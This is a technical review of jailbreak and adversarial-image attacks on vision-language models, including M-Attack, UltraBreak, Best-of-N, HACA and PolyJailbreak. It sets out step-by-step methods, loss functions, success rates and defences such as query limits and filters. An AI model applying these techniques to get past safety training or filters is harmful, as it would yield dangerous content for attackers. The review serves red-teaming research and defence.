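Li and colleagues studied why the methods of that period often failed on newer commercial models. They found that the failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture, with little recognisable detail. The target models sometimes detected an anomaly but could not identify it. When attacks by three earlier methods failed, 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's replies and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

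Their own method, M-Attack, matches a picture's vector to that of a target picture, as in the encoder attack, but it works on a different piece of the picture at each step:

1. Cut a random piece out of the cat picture, covering at least half of its area, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Take the dog picture, either whole or cut in the same way.
3. Run both through three versions of CLIP and average the similarity of their vectors.
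4. Adjust the piece's pixels, within the permitted limit, to raise that average. Then start again with a new piece.

With $T$ and $T'$ for the random cuts, the search looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T,T'} \; \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(E_j(T(x+\delta)),\; E_j(T'(x_{\text{dog}}))\big)$$

The cuts force each large piece of the picture to resemble a dog, which prevents the search from settling on a faint pattern that works only when the whole picture lines up. Because the pieces overlap most in the middle, recognisable detail builds up there. The three versions of CLIP differ in how finely they divide a picture. Li and colleagues chose them so that some would contribute small details and others the overall structure.

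Matching whole pictures to whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates of all the variants, but the lowest success rate on commercial models. The search had fitted the images too closely to the three surrogate encoders. An attacker who looked only at the surrogates' scores would therefore pick the variant that worked worst on commercial models.

M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Li and colleagues also report good transfer to Claude and Gemini models, but the 90% figure doesn't include them. The main test used 100 pictures. The goal was harder than in the Bard study, which counted any wrong description as a success. M-Attack had to make the reply match the subject of a picture the attacker had chosen. The models were among the best commercial products of 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work on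 today's.

### Jailbreak images that worked only on their surrogates

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test with a different goal. They wanted one image that would make a model give harmful yet useful answers to many requests, and that would work on models other than those used to compute it. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. The models combined several image encoders with language models such as Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, so the team could check which shared parts, if any, made transfer more likely.

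The researchers computed images on 30 of the models, one model at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was computed on, usually after fewer than 500 search steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None jailbroke any other model, regardless of whether the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, which set of requests the researchers used, or whether the search started from noise or a photograph.

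Each image computed on one of three ensembles of eight models jailbroke all eight on new requests but failed on every model outside its ensemble. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests that the extra models hardly constrained the search. Apparently, an image can be changed in enough ways to exploit eight models at once without relying on a weakness that models in general share.

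Schaeffer and colleagues tested how similar two models have to be for an image computed on one to work on the other. They attacked one model and tried the image on closely related models that had started from identical parts. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were, and the attacked model's replies scored about 87.5%.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
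|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | About 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes over the training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Training in two stages instead of one | No transfer observed | No transfer observed |

In two-stage training, developers first train only the connector while the language model stays fixed, then train both together. The connector therefore starts joint training in a different state than it would without the first stage. This small difference was enough to stop the attack, even though both models had the same encoder and the same original language model.

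Ensembles also worked better when their models were highly similar to the target. Transfer improved as the number of these surrogates rose from one to two to eight, and with eight the scores were close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception and resisted even the ensemble of eight. Schaeffer and colleagues have no precise definition of "highly similar", so nobody can use the result to predict whether a given target is at risk. The result is most relevant to companies that lightly fine-tune an open model for a product, because an attacker can make similar versions of the same model.

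These findings conflict with a 2024 report by Niu and colleagues that their jailbreak images transferred between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues offer several conjectures about why. Niu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a known refusal phrase, so nonsense counted. They also gave no success rates for the same requests without the image. Schaeffer and colleagues took the prompt from one published example of successful transfer and sent it to the same target model without the image, and the model wrote an almost identical reply.

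They mostly failed to find transferable jailbreak images but do not claim that none exist, and they note that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches.

### UltraBreak

Two years later, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more sophisticated search called UltraBreak. It computes one image on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and changes the usual procedure in two ways.

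At every step of the search, the program rotates the image by up to 15 degrees, rescales it and moves it to a random position on a blank background before calculating the loss. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These restrictions prevent the image from depending on the exact value of any one pixel. The search produced shapes that resembled letters.

They also loosen the target. Under the usual loss, the model must produce exact words. If the target opening is "This is a dog", the search gets no credit for making "puppy" likely. UltraBreak instead compares meanings, using the vectors that the model itself assigns to words:

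$$L_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t)\big)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of all word vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each word at position $t$, and $e_t$ is a weighted average of the vectors of the target words from that position onwards. If the target word is "dog", "puppy" now lowers the loss almost as much. Cui and colleagues found that this made the loss much smoother, so the search over the restricted image was less likely to get stuck.

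The attack's third component is a fixed text template that asks for the answer as a series of steps and dictates the opening words of the reply. Measuring what the image adds requires comparing results with the image to results from the template alone. The table shows this comparison for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on four open models that the search had never used. A safety classifier from the HarmBench project judged the replies.

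| Target | Plain request | Template alone | Template and unrestricted image | Template and UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 80% | 93% |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the attack's success came from the template. On the other three models, the template had little effect and the UltraBreak image raised the success rate by 28 to 62 percentage points, so a universal image computed on one surrogate did transfer to them. Two of the three belong to the same Qwen family as the surrogate, although they come from separate training runs, and the third, GLM, comes from a different developer.

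Some of the replies were of little use to an attacker. Cui and colleagues also scored them with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM.

Results on SafeBench, the test set of Gong and colleagues, are harder to interpret because the models answered many of its questions without any attack. Across five open target models, the average success rate was 41% for plain requests and 71% for UltraBreak. FigStep averaged 67% and did better than UltraBreak on two of the five models, but it needs a new image for every request, whereas UltraBreak uses the same image for all of them.

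Cui and colleagues also tested three small commercial models, for which they left out the most harmful requests.

| Target | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The last two rows come from a separate test on larger models. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the gain on each of the three small models is five to seven requests. A gain on all three makes a chance result less likely. But the comparison is with plain requests, not with the template alone, and on LLaVA-1.6 the template alone accounted for almost the whole effect. These figures therefore can't establish that the image transferred to a commercial model. On GPT-5 the full attack succeeded on one more request than asking directly, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5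 it did worse.

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on the larger models to size. In their tests on open models, transfer improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target, and they expect images computed on bigger surrogates to work on bigger targets. Better safety training or filters at OpenAI and Anthropic would also explain the figures, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

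### Jailbreak Connectivity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report much higher success rates on current commercial models. Their method starts with two jailbreak images for the same request, computed on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and looks for a curved path between them along which every image works. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from one such path succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line. They then search the path for images likely to work on other models.

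To guide that search, they test a collection of jailbreak images on each target and record whether the model answered and whether the answer was harmful. They train two small classifiers on these records, one to predict refusals and one to predict harmful answers, and add the predictions to the loss. The attacker has black-box access but must query the target before computing the image, so this is not pure transfer in the sense used so far.

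With both classifiers, the reported success rate was 70% on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma 3 12B, with GPT-6 as the judge. Removing the refusal classifier lowered these rates to 39% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues removed the classifiers only one at a time, so the rate without any information about the target is unknown. FORCE, a rival method published at CVPR 2026, is designed to keep the search from relying on features specific to the surrogate. It reached 66% and 75% in the same comparison.

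These tests also used images computed for particular requests. A separate, smaller test used a universal image with 40 new requests. The image succeeded on 34 of them on the surrogate and 22 on InternVL3.5, and it was not tested on a commercial model.

On commercial models, the new method's reported averages are 41.9% for GPT-5.6 and 47.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. The paper gives no rate for plain requests. A more serious problem is that, for GPT-5.6, multiplying FigStep's rate in a category by 1.6925 and adding 12.92 gives the new method's rate almost exactly.

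| Category of request | FigStep | Rate from the formula | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 22.03% | 50.21% | 50.21% |
| Legal opinion | 25.52% | 56.11% | 56.11% |
| Political lobbying | 3.54% | 18.91% | 18.91% |
| Financial advice | 27.72% | 59.84% | 59.83% |
| Hate speech | 9.67% | 29.29% | 27.06% |

The formula matches 12 of the 13 categories, all except hate speech, to within 0.02 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a similar formula (multiply by 1.448 and add 19.31) matches 11 of 13. Yet the published standard deviations between runs are about 2 to 6 points, and separate measurements with that much random variation would scatter around a line by a point or more.

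The white-box results contain the same kind of regularity. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the replies, which reflects how predictable their wording is. For plain requests, perplexity equals 0.445 times the success rate plus 4.55, to within about 0.01, in all 39 combinations of model and category. Nothing about the two quantities would produce such an exact relation.

An error in preparing the tables could be responsible. Whatever the cause, the numbers can't be the independent measurements they appear to be, and they aren't evidence about GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro until the team explains them or releases the underlying replies. The transfer rates on InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 don't follow such a formula, but they come from the same paper and need to be repeated independently before anyone relies on them.

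### Whether the newer results contradict the older one

UltraBreak shows that jailbreak images can transfer between models that aren't close relatives. Schaeffer and colleagues' failure to achieve such transfer doesn't contradict this, because they searched for exact target replies without any of UltraBreak's restrictions on the image. Cui and colleagues saw a similar failure when they removed those restrictions. On AdvBench, their unrestricted image succeeded on 63% of requests on the surrogate but only 2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM.

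Older methods failed in the same way in Cui and colleagues' tests. UMK, which optimises an image and a text suffix together, had a 98% success rate on SafeBench against its surrogate model but averaged 20% against the other models, half the rate for plain requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that multimodal models might be inherently more robust to transferred images than image classifiers. The UltraBreak results make that less likely, since a change in the search was enough to make images transfer between open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These studies do not overturn the older conclusion for the largest commercial models. UltraBreak had no clear effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Jailbreak Connectivity tests a different attack, which uses the target's recorded behaviour to fit an image to one request.

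### Why false descriptions may transfer more easily

Images that Li and colleagues computed on three public encoders worked on commercial models, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not transfer a jailbreak from one small open model to another. No single experiment explains the difference, and the explanations below are conjectures with varying support.

Models that describe pictures are trained on different data and in different ways, but they all have to recognise dogs, so they should all recognise a picture with enough dog-like detail as a dog. Li and colleagues built their method on this hypothesis. Developers don't train models to respond to refusal-suppressing images, so there is no comparable reason for different models to respond to the same ones. An image that suppresses one model's refusals may depend on quirks of that model. The letter-like shapes in UltraBreak's image fit this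 explanation, because reading is another skill that models share. But Cui and colleagues did not test whether the shapes cause the transfer.

Another explanation is that an attack transfers less easily when it depends on more parts of the model. To produce a false description, an image only has to change the encoder's output, which the rest of the model then describes as usual. A jailbreak computed on a model's replies also depends on the connector and the language model, which vary more. This explanation has the best support. Sharing an encoder didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues' images transfer, and a difference in the connector's training history was enough to stop them from working. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way visual information enters the language model plays a critical part. The Bard results are consistent with this, since changing encoders' vectors succeeded twice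 as often as changing complete models' wording, although the two methods also differed in other respects.

A jailbreak has to overcome safety training, while an image that only causes a false description does not. This difference can't explain the failures between open models, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images also failed on targets whose language models had no safety training. It may matter more for commercial products.

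Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that their images failed to transfer because the search had so many possible images to choose from. A 20-token text suffix has at most about $10^{100}$ possible versions, while their images had about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. Among that many, a search can find an image that exploits its surrogates' peculiarities rather than a weakness they share with other models. Eight surrogates were as easy to break as one, which supports this. But the number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because images that induce false descriptions do transfer, even though a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in which each colour value may move by up to 16 steps either way still has more than $10^{228{,}000}$ versions. What the image must make the model do seems to matter more than how many images are possible.

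Differences in test setup may also explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues computed a new image for each pair of pictures, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make one image work for many requests, which is harder. Li and colleagues also varied the picture during the search, and UltraBreak's success suggests that this helps jailbreak images too. None of these teams ran a fair comparison, which would pursue both goals with the same surrogates, targets and random changes to the picture.

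An attacker may not need a transferable jailbreak image in the strict sense. Shayegani and colleagues paired vague questions with images containing hidden subjects, in effect using false descriptions to jailbreak the model. They used a single encoder, without random cropping, to compute the images that failed on Bing and Bard. The methods that later fooled GPT-4o might transfer hidden subjects better, but Li and colleagues' success rates don't measure whether the model would then answer the question.

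## Search by repeated queries to a closed model

An attacker who can send the target many inputs and read the replies can do better than one who computes an image on surrogate models without testing it on the target. Each query gives the attacker some information about what to send next, or at least another chance to succeed. This is still black-box access, but the attack requires many queries, and the company that runs the model can see all of them.

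### Estimating a gradient from replies

Suppose the attacker wants a closed model to call a cat a dog. The search needs a score $S(x)$ for how close the reply to picture $x$ comes to "This is a dog". If the service reveals token probabilities, the probability of "dog" will do. If it returns only text, a program can run the reply and the target sentence through a text encoder and measure how similar their vectors are. The search then goes as follows:

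1. Send the current picture and score the reply.
2. Add a random pattern of small changes to all the pixels, send the result and score that reply too.
3. Repeat step 2 with $N$ different patterns.
4. Add the patterns together, giving each a weight equal to the rise in score it caused. A pattern that lowered the score gets a negative weight.
5. Move the picture a step in the resulting direction, within the permitted limit, and return to step 1.

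Steps 1 to 4 calculate a finite-difference estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(S(x+\sigma\delta_n)-S(x)\big)\,\delta_n$$

Here $\delta_n$ is a random pattern and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If the current picture scores 0.40 and two patterns bring it to 0.43 and 0.38, the program adds three parts of the first pattern and subtracts two parts of the second. For small changes, the rise in score is proportional to the pattern's component along the true gradient. With enough patterns, the components in other directions cancel out.

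Errors in the gradient estimate cancel slowly because 100 patterns explore only 100 directions in the space of 150,528 colour values that make up a 224 by 224 picture. Even with a perfectly smooth score, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be about $\sqrt{100/150{,}528}$, or 0.026, so the two would be nearly at right angles. A small step along the estimate still raises the score, but far less than an equal step along the true gradient would. Text replies make estimation harder because a faint change to the picture often leaves the reply unchanged.

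It therefore helps to start from a picture that already partly works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) first computed a picture on surrogates such as CLIP by matching its vector to that of a target picture. They then queried the attacked model with 100 random patterns per step for eight steps, or about 800 queries per picture. The attacked models included LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which are open, but the researchers treated them as closed and used only their replies.

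The transfer stage moved the models' descriptions towards the target text without any queries, and the query stage brought them closer still. The scores measure how similar the reply is to the target text, not how often the attack succeeded, so a reply can score higher for "a dog on a sofa" by mentioning the sofa. *Chain of Attack* (2025) argues that researchers need more practical measures than this similarity score. The models date from 2023, so the results mainly show that an attacker can improve a transferred image using only the model's replies.

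The method works better for getting a model to describe an image falsely than for jailbreaking it. If the model gives the same refusal to all 100 altered pictures, every difference in the formula is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero too.

### Random variation until a reply succeeds

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tests a search that needs only a yes-or-no verdict on each reply. A program randomly changes a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sends it to the target. GPT-4o judges the reply. The program repeats this with new changes until the judge reports a success or it reaches a limit of $N$ tries.

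For text, the program scrambles letters, changes the capitalisation and alters a few characters. For images, it prints the request in a random font, size, colour and position over randomly placed coloured blocks, and sends each picture with the same short line of text. This method resembles FigStep but uses thousands of layouts instead of one. For sound, it starts from recordings of people reading the requests aloud, varies the speed, pitch and volume, and mixes in music, noise and other speech.

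The researchers used 159 requests from the HarmBench test set and read every reply that the judge flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

| Model | Text, up to 10,000 tries | Images, up to 7,200 tries | Sound, up to 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Does not take sound |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | Does not take sound |
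| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 67% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |

The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because they expected an attacker to do the same. Images were less effective than text on every model. Sound was more effective than text on both Gemini models, so a text-only test would have made them look safer than they were.

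Part of the success comes from repetition alone. As a baseline, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unchanged. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate on text was 3.5 times the baseline when they made random changes over the same number of tries. The paper gives ratios of 22 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two models seem to be swapped, because the success rates printed beside the ratios match the other model's row in the paper's cost table. If so, plain repetition succeeded on about 19% of requests on GPT-4o and 2.5% on Claude.

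With images, 500 copies of a plain picture never broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper gives Claude's success rate on varied images as 33% in one place and 56% in another. A separate table has 31.6% after 6,000 tries, which supports the lower figure.)

The changes to the input also matter more than randomness in the model's replies. Reducing that randomness to its minimum lowered success rates on text by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

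All the commercial models in the table date from 2024. A LessWrong post by the *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* team adds a result for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The attack broke it on 69.2% of requests within 3,000 tries, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning training seems to have helped a little. The NeurIPS version of the paper also lists o1 among the models the attack broke. These results can't show how the attack would fare against the commercial models of 2026.

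### Why the curve flattens

If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63.2% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000.

Measured success rates rise much more slowly with repeated tries than they would if all requests were equally hard. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text attacks succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries, 63% within 1,000, and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, the 41% figure would imply a success probability of about 0.5% per try, and the attacks would have succeeded on 99.5% of requests within 1,000 tries.

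Requests differ in difficulty, so the success rate over $K$ requests is an average of many curves:

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big]$$

The table compares a set of equally hard requests with a mixed set, in which a third of the requests succeed on 1% of tries, a third on 0.1% and a third on 0.01%.

| Tries per request | All requests at 0.1% | Mixed requests |
|---|---|---|
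| 10 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 24.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 87.7% |

The success rate on the mixed set starts higher because the easy requests succeed early, then rises more slowly because only the hard ones are left. Hughes and colleagues found evidence that requests differ in difficulty. When they ranked requests by the number of tries needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

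They fitted the measured rates with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text, the left side of the equation (with natural logarithms) is 0.89 at 100 tries, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. It shrinks by a factor of about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in tries, so $b$ is about 0.28. If the trend continued, 100,000 tries would break about 88% of the requests.

A fit to only the first 1,000 tries predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for sound. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often. One cause was the assumption that a request that had not succeeded after 1,000 tries never would.

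*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the curve is a true power law. In his model, the logarithm of a request's success probability roughly follows a bell curve across requests. The share of unbroken requests then falls faster than any fixed power of $N$, but the exponent changes so slowly that the curve looks like a power law over a limited range. This would also make forecasts of attack success from small $N$ too low.

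Biroli's fitted values show why the spread in difficulty matters as much as the typical level. The median success probability per try was about 6% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But for a request two standard deviations harder than the median, it was about 0.15% on the Llama model and 1.5% on the Qwen model, so an attacker would need about ten times as many tries on the Llama model. The figures can't be used to rank the two models by safety, because Biroli set the strength of the random changes separately for each.

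Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential rise. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Once only the hardest request in a set remains, the curve depends only on that request's success probability.

His model used results from up to 100 variations per request to predict success rates at up to 10,000 variations. However, he tested it on five open text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal word vectors. It has not yet been tested on images sent to a commercial model.

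### Whether random variation is optimisation

Hughes and colleagues write that their method "does not require optimization". In one sense they are right. Gradient estimation uses each score to choose the next picture, but Best-of-N draws every variation from the same distribution, so the 5,000th is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Unlike a script such as FigStep, Best-of-N has an objective and a judge, and it uses the judge's verdict to decide which result to keep and when to stop. It therefore belongs at the lowest level of optimised attack, as a random search without learning.

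The inputs it finds are also less reliable than those a gradient search aims for. When the researchers sent successful inputs again, the inputs produced harmful replies only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for sound. They also found no significant relationship between the content of a request and the random changes that made it succeed. Much of the attack's success thus comes from chance, and the attacker gets a harmful reply but not necessarily an input that will work again.

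### Success rates without a limit on tries

If every request has some chance of success, however small, an attacker with unlimited tries will eventually succeed with all of them. The attack success rate would then be 100% for every such model and would not distinguish weak models from strong ones. The rate is informative only when reported with the number of tries, and preferably also with the results of sending the unaltered request the same number of times.

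Cost is another way to express the limit. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the text attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $14 for 100 tries and $1,352 for 10,000, including the judge. The extra spending raised the success rate from 41% to 78%.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives a harmful reply will still appear broken on 63.2% of requests after 1,000 tries per request. This helps explain why Best-of-N lost its lead when *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for such errors.

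Hughes and colleagues removed the false successes they found by hand, so their figures are less exposed to this problem. But a false success could still end the search on a request too early, which made some of their success rates too low.

The value of repeated tries depends on the attacker's goal. A person seeking a harmful answer can discard 9,999 refusals and keep one reply. In a prompt injection, the victim's assistant may process the planted picture only once, so the relevant figure is the success rate on a single try. The success rate over many tries would apply only if the attacker could plant the picture in many places.

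### Query limits, monitoring and filters

Hughes and colleagues' curves show what a query limit might achieve, though the team did not test one. If a provider could hold attackers to 100 tries per request, the success rate on text would fall from 78% to 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 89% to 49% on GPT-4o, and from 50% to 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A limit of 100 queries would also stop the method of Zhao and colleagues during its first step. These figures hold only if the attacker can't open more accounts.

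They also assume that the attack doesn't become more efficient. Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with an opening text that another AI model had refined to weaken refusals. On images, this raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32% to 70% within 6,000 tries. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, three tries with the opening text matched the success rate of 6,000 tries without it. A query limit chosen to stop plain Best-of-N would be far too high to stop the combined attack.

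Repeated failures are a clear signal for account monitoring. At a success probability of 0.1%, an attacker receives an average of 999 failed replies for each success, nearly all to the same request. A provider could also look for near-duplicates. Most text variations become the same sentence once a program restores the spelling and capitals, and the pictures in a gradient estimate differ only by faint noise. Both suggestions are based on how the attacks work, not on measured detection rates. The researchers were able to send many harmful requests, but this is weak evidence of poor monitoring because Anthropic gave them credits and OpenAI helped them access its voice model.

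*LIAR* (2024), which presents a rival attack, points out that people can easily notice the garbled text of Best-of-N and that a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable wording, can stop it. This criticism would not apply to the image version, which varies the text's appearance but not its spelling, so a filter that extracted the words would find an ordinary sentence.

Filters that look for harmful content are a more general defence. In the LessWrong post, the team expected filters on inputs and outputs to change the slope of the curve significantly. Their test of Cygnet, a hardened commercial model from Gray Swan, shows both the benefit and a weakness. Plain Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests within 6,000 tries. Adding a system prompt that made the model reply in the garbled style of the input raised the rate to 67% according to the paper's text, or 86% according to a caption.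 Cygnet's defence had cut off 90% of the replies that the judge flagged, but often only after the model had given some harmful information.

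## Attacks written by another AI model

Best-of-N needs thousands of tries because it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. An attacker can instead have another AI model write the inputs, read each refusal and try a different approach. The two attacks compared most closely below stop after 10 or 15 queries per request, so a limit of 100 would hinder Best-of-N without affecting them.

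### The loop

Suppose the goal is again to make a model call a cat a dog. The attack runs as follows:

1. A proposer, usually a language model, writes a question and a description of a picture. An image generator draws the picture.
2. The program sends the question and the picture to the target, which answers.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answer, perhaps from 1 for "This is a cat" to 5 for "This is a dog".
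4. The proposer receives the answer and the score, and changes the question, the picture or both.
5. The loop ends when the score reaches a set threshold or the program reaches its query limit.

With $P$ for the proposer, $g$ for the goal and $h_t$ for the record of inputs, answers and scores up to step $t$, the next question $x$ and picture $v$ are

$$(x_{t+1}, v_{t+1}) = P(g, h_t)$$

The attacker needs only black-box access to the target. The model writing the attacks can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and change its whole approach, whereas gradient estimation cannot use a refusal.

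The loop comes from text attacks such as PAIR and TAP. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) also describe AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers strategies over repeated conversations and stores them for reuse. *Arondight* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version for pictures. Language models and multimodal models wrote the inputs, guided by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts itself to increase that reward. *Arondight* reports an average success rate of 84.5% across 14 kinds of prohibited content on GPT-4, which is long out of date. *Arondight*'s pictures came from templates and its procedure was fixed, so the program could improve its inputs but not its general approach.

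### The Hierarchical Atomic Combination Attack

The Hierarchical Atomic Combination Attack (HACA) includes the choice of approach in its search. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, used language models to break published jailbreaks into elements and kept 30 of these elements. They sorted them into six groups of five, based on whether they apply to text or pictures and whether they change the arrangement of the material, the apparent purpose of the request, or how characters and pixels are encoded. Each attack takes one element from every group, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations.

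For a request $q$ and a target $F$, the program looks for

$$\max_{s \,\in\, \mathcal{S}_1 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{S}_6} \; J\big(F(G_T(s_T, q),\; G_I(s_I, q))\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_1$ to $\mathcal{S}_6$ are the groups, $s_T$ is the three text elements of the combination $s$, and $s_I$ is its three picture elements. $G_T$ writes the text, $G_I$ makes the picture, and $J$ is the judge's score. The problem is discrete because nothing lies halfway between two elements, so there is no gradient to follow.

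In practice, a language model acts as the planner and chooses the combination. It is instructed to pick text and picture elements that support each other and to avoid ones that interfere. It is not guaranteed to find the best combination, and with ten queries per request it can test only a tiny share of the possible combinations. Zhao and colleagues call the planner "history-aware", but their formula for its choice contains only the request and the library of elements, so it is unclear how much the planner learns from earlier replies.

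The test used 350 requests from seven categories of SafeBench, excluding the three expert-advice categories. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. The best-performing competing method was *IDEATOR* (2025), which also uses a multimodal model and an image generator to create the inputs but has no library of elements.

| Target | Plain request | FigStep | IDEATOR | HACA |
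|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 16.0% | 31.7% | 81.4% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.4% | 83.1% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| VLGuard (LLaVA-1.5 with extra safety training) | 30.0% | 7.7% | 61.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6% | 20.0% | 74.6% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.7% | 5.7% | 64.6% | 97.7% |

HACA averages 95.5% over the five models. The other baselines were HADES, SI-Attack and QR-Attack, which is based on MM-SafetyBench. The paper also lists TreeTeaming as a baseline but gives no results for it.

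HACA and IDEATOR could each make ten queries per request, an allowance that the paper doesn't extend to FigStep, so extra tries explain part of HACA's lead over it. They can't explain all of it on GPT-5. A table of how often the planner used each element implies 947 attempts and 492 successes, or 52% per attempt. (Since 492 is more than 350, this table must cover a larger set of requests than the main test.)

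The comparison with IDEATOR and HADES has a more serious problem. On the four models other than GPT-5, multiplying either method's average harm score in a category by 30.2 and subtracting 38.7 gives its success rate to within half a percentage point in 51 of 56 cases. The two measures should rise together, but not this exactly, because a failed reply can score 1, 2 or 3. In HACA's own results, an average score of 4.80 goes with success rates of 94%, 98% and 100%. In three categories, HADES on LLaVA also has the same average score and success rate as IDEATOR on InternVL. The GPT-5 results don't fit the formula this way, but until Zhao and colleagues explain the figures for the other four models, HACA's lead over the two methods on those models is unproven.

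### PolyJailbreak

*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a library of strategies with reinforcement learning. Its program first queries the target about its safety rules and looks up published information about the target. It then chooses how to alter the text, how to make or alter the picture, and which style of persuasion to use. GPT-3.5 writes the input and DeepSeek-V3 judges the reply.

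The reward rises with the harmfulness of the reply and falls with refusals and extra steps. It also includes terms for variety and for how closely the text matches a reference answer written in advance. After two failures in a row, the program starts again with new strategies. It stops after 15 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested 400 requests on eight models. To find out what the text and the pictures each contributed, they also tested the program's text without its pictures, and its pictures with the original request.

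| Input | Average of eight models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 8.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Altered text only | 58.6% | 71.0% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Original request with altered picture | 21.1% | 9.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| Altered text and picture | 83.3% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 34.5% |

Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the altered text and the altered pictures each succeeded on about a quarter of the requests. Together they succeeded on nearly all of them, far more than the half they would have covered if each had worked on entirely different requests. Testing them separately would have greatly underestimated the risk, as Krishnan and colleagues found with sound and text.

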